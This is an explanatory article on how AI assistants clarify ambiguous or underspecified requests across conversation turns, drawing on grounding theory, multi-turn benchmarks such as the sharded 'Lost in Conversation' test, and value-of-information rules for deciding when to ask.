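# How well AI assistants work out what a user wants over several turns

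## What it means to settle a request in conversation

People often give a chat or voice assistant a request that leaves some details open, then settle them over the next few turns. A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the assistant. Suppose a user types "Move my meeting with Sam to Thursday" to an assistant that can edit their calendar. The calendar has two meetings with Sam, a one-to-one and a budget review, and "Thursday" could mean this week or next. The request therefore has four possible meanings, and only the user knows which one they intended.

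A request is ambiguous when its words fit two or more distinct meanings, as "my meeting with Sam" and "Thursday" both do here. A request is underspecified when it leaves out details the assistant needs to carry it out as the user wishes. The Sam request is also underspecified because it doesn't include an hour. The user may want to keep the meeting's old time, or may be busy then and prefer the afternoon. The assistant can ask a clarifying question to find out which meaning or missing detail the user has in mind. Or it can give a premature answer, which is a full answer given before it has the information it needs. For example, it could move the budget review to this Thursday and report the job done.

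Researchers often treat the two faults as one. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, call a query underspecified when the user's goal doesn't follow with certainty from the words. Without other information, an assistant might give each of the four readings of the Sam request a probability of one in four. If this user reschedules the one-to-one every other week, the probabilities change, but no reading becomes certain, so the request is still underspecified.

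A request can have many good answers without being underspecified. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, give "Write a poem about AI" as a well-specified request, although countless poems would satisfy it. "Recommend me a good book" is underspecified, because what counts as good depends on the reader's age, interests and language. An assistant that asks a list of questions before writing the poem is probably over-asking, which means asking when the request is already clear or continuing to ask after the user has settled the intent.

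### How people do it

Leaving things out is normal and mostly sensible. Su and Healey (2026) point out in *Clarification Is Not Enough* that it makes talk efficient, especially between people who share a perspective. A colleague who had spent the morning on the budget with the user would know at once which meeting had to move. Omissions cause problems when the listener lacks that background, as in Su and Healey's example of someone who mentions a trip and asks what to pack without naming the destination or the season.

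The standard psychological account of how people establish understanding in conversation is Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991). It starts from common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and know they share. Grounding means adding what someone has just said to that common ground. In a recorded conversation they quote, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then says no. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had only presented his question when he finished the sentence. He hadn't succeeded in asking it until Barbara accepted it by showing that she understood, which here took a further short exchange.

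Clark and Brennan hold that a listener has understood enough when both people believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. They call this the grounding criterion, and how much understanding it requires depends on the stakes. If an assistant guesses wrong about a coffee with Sam, the user has to send a second message, but a wrong guess about a budget review with eight people causes more trouble.

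People also want positive evidence that they have been understood, not just the absence of a complaint. Nods and "uh huh" supply some of it, and so does a partner's continued attention. A typed chat has little of either, so users rely more on the relevant next turn, a reply that makes sense only if the listener understood. Here a bare "Done" is nearly worthless because it fits all four readings equally well. A reply such as "I've moved the budget review to Thursday of next week" lets the user catch a mistake.

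According to the older principle of least effort, speakers should produce the shortest utterance that the listener will fully understand. Clark and Brennan reject this principle because speakers are short of time, make slips, and often don't know enough about the listener to design the perfect sentence. They argue that people instead minimize the joint effort of both parties, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, had already applied this idea to phrases that refer to something. The speaker offers a simple noun phrase, and the speaker and listener repair, expand or replace it until both accept it.

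On this view, "my meeting with Sam" is a reasonable first attempt. To be more specific, the user would have to open the calendar, notice the second meeting and write a longer sentence. The assistant already has the calendar and can ask, "The budget review?" A short request followed by a short question takes the least effort for the two of them combined, provided that the assistant needed to ask.

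People often ask for clarification in conversation. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied 48.5 hours of informal conversation in twelve languages from eight language families. They found 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled trouble and the speaker fixed it, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Three kinds of signal covered most cases in every language. A listener can signal trouble without identifying it ("Huh?"), ask about one part of what was said ("Who?"), or offer a guess for confirmation ("She had a boy?"). For the Sam request, these would be "Sorry?", "Which meeting?" and "The budget review?". People tend to use the most specific kind they can, although "Huh?" would be less work for them. The question and answer together were about as long as the one turn they fixed.

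The figure of 1.4 minutes is not a target for an assistant, though, because it comes from families and friends talking while they cooked, ate or played games, and many of the repairs dealt with hearing. Noise during the troublesome turn raised the estimated chance that a repair would open with a "Huh?" from 39% to 78%. Typed text has no noise of that kind, but the other party can just leave. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* describes repair on that discussion site, in its subtitle, as "widely initiated but often uncompleted". The manner of asking found in the twelve languages, which is specific, brief and soon finished, does carry over to assistants.

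### What a chat model reads

Each time the user sends a message, the software around a chat model assembles a transcript of every turn so far from both sides, usually preceded by instructions from the developer. The model processes the whole transcript and writes the next message. Herlihy and colleagues describe a chatbot as a fixed mapping from the conversation so far to the next reply. Nothing inside the model changes between turns, so whatever the two parties have settled exists only as words in the transcript.

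Suppose the assistant has asked which of two meetings to move, and the user answers "the budget one". Those three words mean very little on their own, but the model can connect them to the calendar because the transcript still contains its question and the original request. If the assistant guessed wrong in its first turn, however, that guess also stays in the assistant history (the model's own earlier replies), and the model reads it again every time it writes a reply.

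Two kinds of training shape what the model writes next. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rewards some of the model's outputs, and training makes those outputs more likely. In human preference training, people compare replies to the same message, and training makes the model more likely to give the sort of reply they pick. Herlihy and colleagues suspect that human preference training teaches models to answer immediately.

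### How often requests fall short, and how often models ask

To find out how common the problem is, Herlihy and colleagues drew 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and had a language model grade them. More than 23% were severely underspecified, meaning that they lacked an important fact and were hard to answer well without it. One user asked for places to park near 72nd Street without naming a city. The figure is rough because the grading model had passed a check only on artificial queries. The share may also be higher among the general public, since many OpenAssistant users had experience with prompting.

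In a much larger and more recent study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations held on Claude.ai in April and May 2026. On a six-point scale of how precisely users word their requests, the most common score was 2, which means the request gave a general direction but lacked precision. Friction, defined as anything that slowed the user's progress, occurred in 49.7% of the conversations. In 18.8% of those, the source was an underspecified request alone, and in another 42.0% the model also misread the underspecified request. Underspecified requests therefore contributed to friction in about 30% of all conversations.

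The 30% could include conversations in which Claude asked a question and got a useful answer, because the definition of friction covers clarification loops. It is therefore not a failure rate. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers never saw the conversations, to protect privacy. They had tuned the labelling instructions on samples of only ten public conversations, which is a weak check. Still, two quite different methods both indicate that such requests are common.

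The counts of clarifying questions in models' messages are older. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with human teachers, emotional supporters and fundraisers. For each message these people wrote in a conversation, GPT-3.5 wrote an alternative from the transcript up to that point. Its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain an act of grounding (a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgment). In the teaching conversations, 3.8% of the teachers' messages and 0.6% of the model's contained a clarifying question. In the other two settings, none of the model's messages did.

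Real logs from the same era look similar at first. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled conversations from WildChat, a public set of chats with OpenAI models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The models clarified in 2% of their turns and the users in 6%. This is the source of the much-repeated finding that models clarify three times less often than humans, but the humans in that comparison are the models' own users. The study also included MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant, and those human assistants clarified in 2% of their turns too. The tasks in the three sets differ, so the match may be partly luck. It still shows that a low rate of asking proves nothing by itself, because the rate doesn't measure what matters, which is whether the assistant asks when a request needs clarifying.

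Older models did badly at this. Shaikh and colleagues used WildChat to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests sorted by whether the user was likely to need a clarifying or follow-up question from the assistant. Models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the appropriate initiative in 2.22% of the cases that called for it. They were right in 96% of the cases that called for just an answer, as expected of models that nearly always just answer. A trained forecasting model sorted the requests. It was not very accurate, but the benchmark kept only cases it had predicted correctly and with high confidence. Failing to ask a needed question also had consequences. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn was an attempt to fix a misunderstanding was 12% at the start and 30% if the user's previous turn had been one too.

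All of those models are history now. Shao and colleagues, who had the newest logs, did not count Claude's clarifying questions, so for recent systems the evidence comes from tests and one small user study. It is mixed:

- *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested research agents, systems that search for material and write up an answer. Every agent, GPT-5.4 with tools included, most often went ahead without any sign of having noticed the gap in the request. When an agent did notice, it usually stated an assumption and carried on.
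- *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with details removed. In trials where the agent asked anything at all, GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38%, while Google's Gemini models were the likeliest to ask too little, in 31%.
- *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) recorded real dialogues between healthcare professionals and an assistant that turns plain questions into database queries. Questions that users worded freely drew a request for clarification 24.8% of the time, against 1.8% for questions with fixed wording. Of 42 such exchanges, 36 needed a single round.

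Of the results here, the clinical one is closest to the human pattern. The assistant asked questions when the wording was vague, rarely asked otherwise, and quickly settled the request with the user. The result covers only one assistant in one narrow field, but it makes it hard to argue that models can't clarify requests or that users won't tolerate clarifying questions. "Models don't ask" also no longer describes the field as a whole, since one current model typically asks too many questions.

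### Two kinds of multi-turn test

However many logs researchers collect, they cannot look up what each user really wanted. Tests avoid this problem by fixing an intent in advance that the evaluator knows and the assistant does not. A language model, called a simulated user, then plays the user in the conversation. Often the same model or another one also grades the result, which is known as model-as-judge. Su and Healey used GPT-4o for both roles. As the user, it was given the right clarifying question and its answer, and it revealed the answer only if the tested model's question meant the same thing. As the judge, it compared the final answer with the correct one and output yes or no.

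A test can have many turns without measuring how well a model clarifies a request. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, observe that most multi-turn tests are episodic, with each turn a separate subtask that a grader can mark in isolation. MT-Bench, a popular test from 2023, is an example. An episodic version of the Sam case might begin with "Move my budget review with Sam to Thursday of next week, same time" and go on to "Now write Sam a note about the change." The second turn depends on the first, so the model has to keep track of the conversation, but neither request is missing information that the model would need to ask for. The model therefore loses nothing by never asking a question, and asking one would waste a turn.

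In the other kind of test, the turns together make up one request. Laban and Hayashi took complete tasks from existing benchmarks and cut them into pieces. One is a school problem about a boy named Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and who needs 60. The answer to the whole problem is five hours. The cut-up version opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and any number a model gives at that point is premature. Because the same task also exists in one piece, scores on the two versions can be compared directly, and the models of 2025 scored about 25 points lower when the request came in parts.

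Even this design is a better test of waiting for details than of asking for them. Laban and Hayashi's simulated user keeps providing pieces of the request, at most one per turn, whether or not the assistant asks. An assistant can therefore do well by waiting, as long as it doesn't commit itself early and combines the pieces correctly at the end. In an experiment with film recommendations by Herlihy and colleagues, the simulated user revealed a preference only when the chatbot asked about it. With a user like that, an assistant that never asks about Sam has to guess which meeting to move.

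## How much performance falls when a request arrives in pieces

Laban and Hayashi took the snowball problem from a benchmark called GSM8K and cut it into five pieces, which they call shards. In substance, the pieces are:

1. How long will it be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. His opponent is his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60 of them.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

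By the fourth turn, the user has not yet said that eight snowballs melt every hour, so dividing 60 by 20 gives three hours. With the melting, Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour and needs five hours. A model that said "three hours" at the fourth turn did the arithmetic correctly but answered too early, and its answer stays in the transcript.

### Splitting the requests

A language model did most of the splitting, dividing each request into segments and then rewording each segment as something a user might type. The first piece always states the overall aim, and each later piece adds one detail. The later pieces must make sense in any order, and all the pieces together must keep everything in the original request. Laban and Hayashi dropped any request that produced fewer than three segments because it had too little to spread over a conversation.

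The researchers then tested whether the rewording had lost any information. A model attempted each request 30 times: ten times in its original wording, ten times with the pieces as a list in a single message, and ten times with that list shuffled. If the model's score on either list was below 80% of its score on the original wording, they threw the request out. Two of the researchers reviewed and edited the rest by hand. This left 627 requests from six kinds of task.

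### Running the conversation

Each model attempted every request in three conditions. In the full condition, it received the original text, and in the concatenated condition, it received the pieces as a list in one message. In the sharded condition, it talked to a user simulated by the small model GPT-4o-mini.

The simulated user has access to all the pieces and the conversation so far. It opens with the overall aim, then on each later turn picks the one piece that fits best and rewords it slightly. If the assistant asks how many snowballs Jay needs, the simulated user should answer 60. The assistant isn't told that the request is incomplete or that more details will follow.

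After each turn, GPT-4o-mini also sorts the assistant's reply into one of seven types:

- An answer attempt contains a complete answer.
- A clarification is one short question about one aspect of the request.
- An interrogation asks several questions at once.
- A discussion talks the problem through without answering it or asking anything.
- Hedging offers several answers, each for a different assumption.
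- A refusal declines to answer and asks for nothing.
- A missing reply is empty.

The software scores only answer attempts. It extracts the number, query or code from each one and marks it by the rules of the benchmark the task came from. The conversation ends at the first correct answer, or when the user has no pieces of the request left. Its score is that of its best answer attempt.

This scoring rule favours the sharded condition because a model gets up to five tries at the snowball problem when the problem arrives in five pieces, but only one when it arrives whole. A lucky guess of "five hours" on the second turn would earn full marks and end the conversation.

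In two of the six tasks, captioning a table and summarizing documents, the instructions require the assistant to produce an updated version at every turn, so it has no real chance to ask questions. For the other four tasks, the researchers checked a sample of conversations by hand and found that errors by the simulated user or the marking software had disadvantaged the assistant in fewer than 2% of those conversations.

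### Average, aptitude and unreliability

A chat model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Laban and Hayashi therefore ran every request ten times in each condition. If the ten scores, each from 0 to 100, are S₁ to S₁₀, their three measures are:

- **Average performance:** P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₁₀) / 10
- **Aptitude:** A = the 90th percentile of the ten scores
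- **Unreliability:** U = A − the 10th percentile of the ten scores

Each measure is calculated for one request at a time and then averaged over requests. If a model tries the snowball problem ten times and scores 100, 0, 100, 100, 0, 100, 0, 100, 100 and 0, its average is 60. The 10th percentile of those scores is 0 and the 90th is 100, so aptitude and unreliability are both 100. If the model then writes a summary ten times and scores 60 every time, its average is again 60, but aptitude is 60 and unreliability is 0.

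Across a whole benchmark, too, the same average can come from different levels of aptitude and unreliability. Laban and Hayashi imagine a model that averages 60 on ten requests. It might solve six of them every time and never solve the other four, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might solve nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and always fail the last, which gives 90 for both measures and means that the user's result on those nine depends on luck.

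Aptitude is a generous measure on the four of the six tasks where answers are either right or wrong. A request that the model solves in two runs out of ten still gets an aptitude of 100. So if aptitude stays high in the sharded condition, the model can still solve the task sometimes, but a user who asks once may get a wrong answer.

### What happened to fifteen models

The experiment covered 15 models from eight developers and took more than 200,000 simulated conversations, at a cost of about $5,000. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest in the group, had these average scores:

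| Task | What the model has to produce | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database | A database query from a question in plain English | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Actions | Commands to other software, such as a music player | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Math | The answer to a school word problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
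| Summary | A summary of about 20 documents, with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The database task had the largest drop in points. One of its full requests is for the names of stores that stock more products than the average store. When that request is split up, the user first says "Let's find large stores" and only later explains what "large" means.

Across all models and tasks, scores were on average 39% lower when the request arrived in pieces than when it arrived whole. The fall ranged from 34% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to about 50% for OLMo 2, a small open model. Scores fell in 87 of the 88 pairings of model and task. The exception was Cohere's Command A, which gained 0.2 points on table captions. Strong models lost about as large a share of their score as weak ones. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they reply, fell about as far as the rest.

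The 39% is the average of the percentage drops for each model and task. The paper's introduction describes the same result as a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a relative drop of only 28%. The averages over the whole table of results are about 66 and 40 points, so the 90% and 65% can't be those averages. The 2025 preprint by Laban and Hayashi has 39% in the abstract but 35% in the caption of the opening figure. The version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has 39% in both places.

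Most of the loss came from bad runs. Average aptitude fell from 76 to 65, or about 15% (16% in the paper's text), while average unreliability rose from about 24 to 50, or 112%. For GPT-4.1, the 90th-percentile score dropped from 82 to 71, and the 10th-percentile score dropped from 68 to 24. A user could therefore count on a decent result from GPT-4.1 in a poor run only if the request was complete. In the full condition, the more able models were also more reliable, but in the sharded condition all the models were similarly unreliable.

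### What the controls rule out

The pieces are worded slightly differently from the original request, which might have made the tasks harder. The concatenated condition tests this by delivering the reworded pieces together as a list. Models kept about 95% of their score on the original requests. This was partly inevitable, because the researchers had already discarded requests that did badly as a list. But models scored far lower when the same list arrived one line at a time, and the wording can't account for that drop. The rewording did matter somewhat for the three weakest models, which kept only 86% to 92% of their original score when they received the pieces together.

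Long transcripts are also known to cause models trouble, but apart from the summaries, these conversations typically fit within 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), well within what all 15 models could handle.

Splitting a request across just two messages made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini less reliable, so the problem doesn't depend on users revealing one small fact at a time. Laban and Hayashi tested this by taking 31 requests with eight pieces each and regrouping the pieces into anywhere from one message to eight. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with everything in one message to 49 with two, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 32 to 45.

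The paper also says that how finely the user splits a request makes little difference. Its results for GPT-4o don't really support that, because unreliability kept rising, to 71 at eight messages. The requests in this test were also unusually complicated, with eight pieces each, while most in the main experiment had three to five. Even when such a request is split into only two messages, the first leaves out about four details. Performance may fall less for someone who forgets one detail and adds it in a second message.

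Randomness in the model's choice of words is another possible explanation. It is controlled by a setting called temperature, which the main experiment left at the default of 1. At zero, a model almost always picks the most likely next word. Lowering the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 in the full condition. In the sharded condition, setting both the assistant and the simulated user to zero only reduced it from 41.0 to 29.7. Models aren't perfectly repeatable even at zero, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

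In the same experiment, some of the unreliability came from the simulated user. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability fell from 49.8 to 38.5 when only the user's temperature was set to zero and the assistant's stayed at the default. A model's sharded score can therefore vary partly because the simulated user phrases or orders the pieces differently from run to run.

GPT-4o's average over four tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2 when the researchers told it that the user might leave out information and that it could ask for clarification. Failing to realize that more details were coming therefore probably explains little of the loss. Repeating earlier pieces in later messages recovered more of it, though not all.

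Translation was the only task in which performance did not fall. The user supplied a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time, and the model translated everything it had received so far. On a measure of how closely the wording matches a human translation, GPT-4o scored 35.9 in the full condition and 40.9 in the sharded one, and GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 and 42.1. Multiple turns therefore do not lower performance by themselves. Two new German sentences leave the earlier translation unchanged, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. The measure may miss faults in how well the sentences fit together, but performance certainly did not collapse as it did in the other tasks.

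### Newer models

The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2026. The newest models it tested date from the spring of 2025. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) reports concerns within the award committee that the models were dated, though the committee considered the paper's conclusions still relevant.

Laban's team has since run the test on newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026), the drop in performance shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks. A Provenance Brief news digest of the same title (2026) lists GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 among the newer models.

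The Decoder attributes the 33% figure to a post on X, and the project's own page, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026), still lists only the original 39%. The Decoder's headline presents 33% as a maximum, but the article compares it with the old average. The article also describes the rerun as comparing the sharded and concatenated conditions, whereas the 39% compares sharded with full. The original fall was roughly 36% when measured from the concatenated condition. If the rerun used that baseline, the improvement was about three percentage points, not six.

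A fuller account of newer models comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. In September they published results for five models on the same 627 requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gaps between the full and sharded conditions were:

| Model | Full score minus sharded score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
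| Qwen3-14B | 0.224 |

All five models still did worse when the request came in pieces. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete requests, but Luna's score fell the least. Scores again fell sharply across models on the actions and database tasks. On code and maths, the fall varied much more between models, and scores on summaries changed the least.

Luna's 0.137 is a drop of 13.7 points out of 100, whereas the original 39% is a share of the model's score in the full condition, so comparing them directly overstates the improvement. GPT-4.1, for example, lost 47 points on the database task and 13 on summaries, but both were falls of about half. Across the five models in the newer study, the average gap was 0.186 and the average sharded score was about 0.55, so scores fell by roughly a quarter. That is better than 39%, but not dramatically so.

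Even that comparison is uncertain, because Li and colleagues changed the test. They ran each request once at temperature zero, so they couldn't measure unreliability as Laban and Hayashi had. They also scored only the assistant's final output, so a model got no credit for an earlier correct answer if its final one was wrong.

GPT-4o was tested in both studies, and its results show how much such changes can matter. It lost about 28 points in the original experiment and 19 in the newer one, which is surprising because the newer scoring rule is harsher on sharded conversations. Whatever the cause, the nine-point difference is about as large as the gap between Luna and Qwen3-14B, so it is safer to compare models within the newer study. Under its rules, Luna lost 5.6 points less than GPT-4o. That is progress, although DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B both lost more than the older GPT-4o.

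One fall in performance can be larger than another in points but smaller as a percentage. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 factual questions that require several linked facts into pieces, and ran each question five times on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.6-27B. They scored the best answer in each conversation by how far its words overlapped with the correct one. When the models answered from memory, scores fell from 23.0 to 19.0, a loss of 4 points or 17%. When the models could search a collection of documents, scores fell by 5.1 points, but this was only 11.7% because they had started much higher. Unreliability rose by 47%. The fall grew to 16.3% when the system searched with only the user's latest message instead of all of the user's messages.

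The choice of which turn to score affects results in other tests too. In *DistressBench* (2026), which assesses how models respond to people in crisis, models met an additional 13.5% of the marking criteria when they got credit for any turn instead of only the last. The choice of baseline can also determine whether a model appears to gain or lose from receiving a request in pieces. *SCB* (2026) applies the sharded design to models that listen and speak. GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% in the sharded condition, which was 6.6 points above its score in the full condition (70.0%) but 5.0 points below its score in the concatenated one (81.6%).

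None of the studies that compare the same request whole and in pieces includes a flagship model released in the autumn of 2026. The newest models with published results are GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B. Some tests of multi-turn work are more recent. *ToolTurns* (2026), from November, starts from 2,620 underspecified requests to agents that use software tools. Every model it evaluated did worse on the two follow-up requests than on the initial one. However, the follow-ups are new requests and may be harder, so those results are weak evidence of how much splitting a single request lowers performance.

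### The trouble with a passive user

The simulated user rarely objects to a wrong answer. If the assistant says that Jay will be ready in three hours, a real user might reply, "No, you've forgotten that some of them melt." The simulated user is more likely to mention the melting without saying that the answer was wrong, so the assistant has to work that out itself.

Such a user also gives an assistant little reason to ask good questions, because it reveals the facts anyway. An assistant that asks three short questions in one message would probably get only one new fact, although a person could easily answer all three. Laban and Hayashi's results could therefore overstate how much trouble an assistant would have with a cooperative user.

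The researchers accept that their conversations don't represent natural ones. They describe the experiment as a controlled stress test of how models behave, not how people do. But they argue that real conversations are probably harder, because their simulated user makes its aim clear at the start, has supplied everything by the end, and doesn't change its mind or give up in frustration. People are less thorough than this. Laban and Hayashi cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2025) in which hired annotators tried to convey complete requests through a chat and succeeded only 34% of the time.

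That is a good reason to expect more failures in real use, but a weaker reason to expect the conversation itself to cause a larger gap, because a model can't lose track of a detail the user never supplied. The argument also leaves out the ways people help, such as pointing out mistakes, answering several questions at once and saying when there is more to come. It isn't known whether this help outweighs the extra difficulty. To find out, researchers would need to have real people bring the same 627 requests to the same models, and compare the results with those of the full condition.

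Tests with real users' words provide only limited evidence of how much performance falls when a request arrives in pieces. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses patients' actual questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score dropped from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next turn, and GPT-4o's dropped from 58.2 to 50.2. These drops are consistent with the researchers' expectation that natural conversation is hard for models. But a patient's second question may be harder than the first, and the reported scores don't include a version with all the information in one message, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the conversation.

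## Deciding whether to ask, and what to ask

An assistant can do well in Laban and Hayashi's test by waiting for details, but a real user who types "Move my meeting with Sam to Thursday" may add nothing until the assistant replies. The assistant has to notice that the request has several meanings, judge whether a question is worth the user's trouble, and then decide what to ask. Models that can do one of these steps often fail at the next.

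### Noticing that a request has several meanings

The wording of the Sam request is enough to show that "Thursday" might mean this week or next, but an assistant has to open the calendar to see that "my meeting with Sam" fits two meetings. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) makes the same distinction between ambiguity that shows in the wording and ambiguity that takes knowledge to notice. When a user asks a question like "Who won?", an assistant can do little more than ask for more detail. Once it has found the two meetings with Sam, it can offer the user a choice between them.

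Many ordinary web searches are ambiguous in ways that take knowledge to notice. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from Google users. In the most carefully checked parts of the data, more than half of the questions had at least two plausible answers. One question was when the first Harry Potter film came out, and Wikipedia gives both 4 November 2001, for the London premiere, and 16 November, for the general release. Most people who ask that probably want the second date, so a question can count as ambiguous in AmbigQA without needing clarification.

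Early chat models were poor at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contains about 12,000 requests covering eight kinds of ambiguity, including words with two meanings, missing dates and instructions that contradict themselves. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, classified them as ambiguous or clear with 54% accuracy, little better than chance. Several smaller models labeled most requests ambiguous, even clear ones. Giving the models examples or letting them reason before deciding helped only slightly.

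Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models that notice ambiguity also act on it. They took 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear, and gave them to ten models in two ways. In one, the model had to judge whether the question was ambiguous. In the other, it had to answer the question, and GPT-5-nano then checked whether the reply contained a clarifying question. These are the results for five of the models, in percent:

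| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged clear | Asked about an ambiguous question | Asked about a clear question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 38.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 48.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 38.4 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 69.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 94.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The models almost never asked for clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, did so slightly more often when the question was clear than when it was ambiguous. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards replies that people rate as helpful, and that admitting uncertainty doesn't earn that reward.

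The word "Knowing" in the title overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity. GPT-4o caught 80% of the ambiguous questions partly because it called most questions ambiguous, including 62% of the clear ones. With the two kinds of question weighted equally, none of the ten models was right more than about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that asked whenever it saw ambiguity would therefore also have asked people to clarify questions that were already clear. The set-up may also partly explain the low rates of asking, because Su and Cardie told the models to answer and there was no user to reply.

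Six of the ten models got worse at spotting ambiguous questions when given relevant Wikipedia passages, and GPT-4o's score fell from 80% to 62%. This is odd, since the AmbigQA workers had found many of the ambiguities by reading Wikipedia. Su and Cardie think the models take the passages as a sign that the question has an answer.

The ten models are old, and some current ones ask too often. But more reasoning doesn't automatically fix the problem. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that reasoning models asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased.

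### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the assistant has noticed all four meanings of the Sam request and, from the user's past behaviour, gives them these probabilities:

| | This Thursday | Next Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Budget review | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The right change to the calendar scores 1 and any wrong change scores 0. If the assistant acts without asking, its best guess is the one-to-one this Thursday, which is right 40% of the time.

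If the assistant asks only which meeting the user means, it still has to guess the week. It will guess this Thursday whatever the reply, because that is the more likely week for both meetings. It will then be right 60% of the time, since there is a 40% chance that the user wants the one-to-one this Thursday and a 20% chance that they want the budget review that day. If it asks only which Thursday, it will guess the one-to-one for either week and be right 70% of the time, 40% for this Thursday plus 30% for the other. Asking both questions settles the request.

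Questions cost the user time and attention. Let each one cost 0.05, which means that the user minds being asked as much as a five-point drop in the chance of the right result. The choices are then worth:

| What the assistant does | Chance of being right | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Asks which meeting | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Asks which Thursday | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
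| Asks both | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The assistant should ask a question when the expected gain in its chance of being right is greater than the penalty for asking. After each reply, it applies this rule again with new probabilities. If the user says "this Thursday", the probability that they mean the one-to-one is 0.4 / 0.6, or two in three, so asking about the meeting would gain 0.33. If the user says "next Thursday", the probability of the one-to-one is three in four, so asking would gain 0.25. Both gains are well above the penalty of 0.05. But if the user has grown impatient and the penalty for a second question is 0.30, the assistant should ask it only after "this Thursday".

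Asking a question can improve the chance of guessing correctly by no more than the chance that the current guess is wrong. If the probability that the user meant this Thursday's one-to-one were 0.97, even a perfect question would add at most 0.03, less than the 0.05 needed to justify asking. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, illustrate this with "She's from Boston", which could refer to Boston, Georgia, but hardly ever does. In their test on AmbigQA questions, a clarifying question and its answer raised GPT-3's accuracy by 18 points when every meaning counted equally, but by only 10 points when meanings were weighted by how common they are among real users.

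The idea of putting a price on information is much older than chatbots. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the rule for language models in a general form:

- **Value of acting now:** V = the expected value of the best action, given what the assistant currently believes
- **Value of a question:** VoI = (the average of V over the possible replies) − (V now)
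- **Rule:** ask the question with the largest VoI − cost, provided that this is above zero

### Costly mistakes and unclear replies

The general form allows some mistakes to be worse than others. Suppose a wrong change now scores −1 instead of 0, because other people get a notice and rearrange their day. Acting at once is then worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.20, while asking both questions is still worth 0.90. The benefit of each question doubles, so the assistant should accept up to twice the penalty for asking it.

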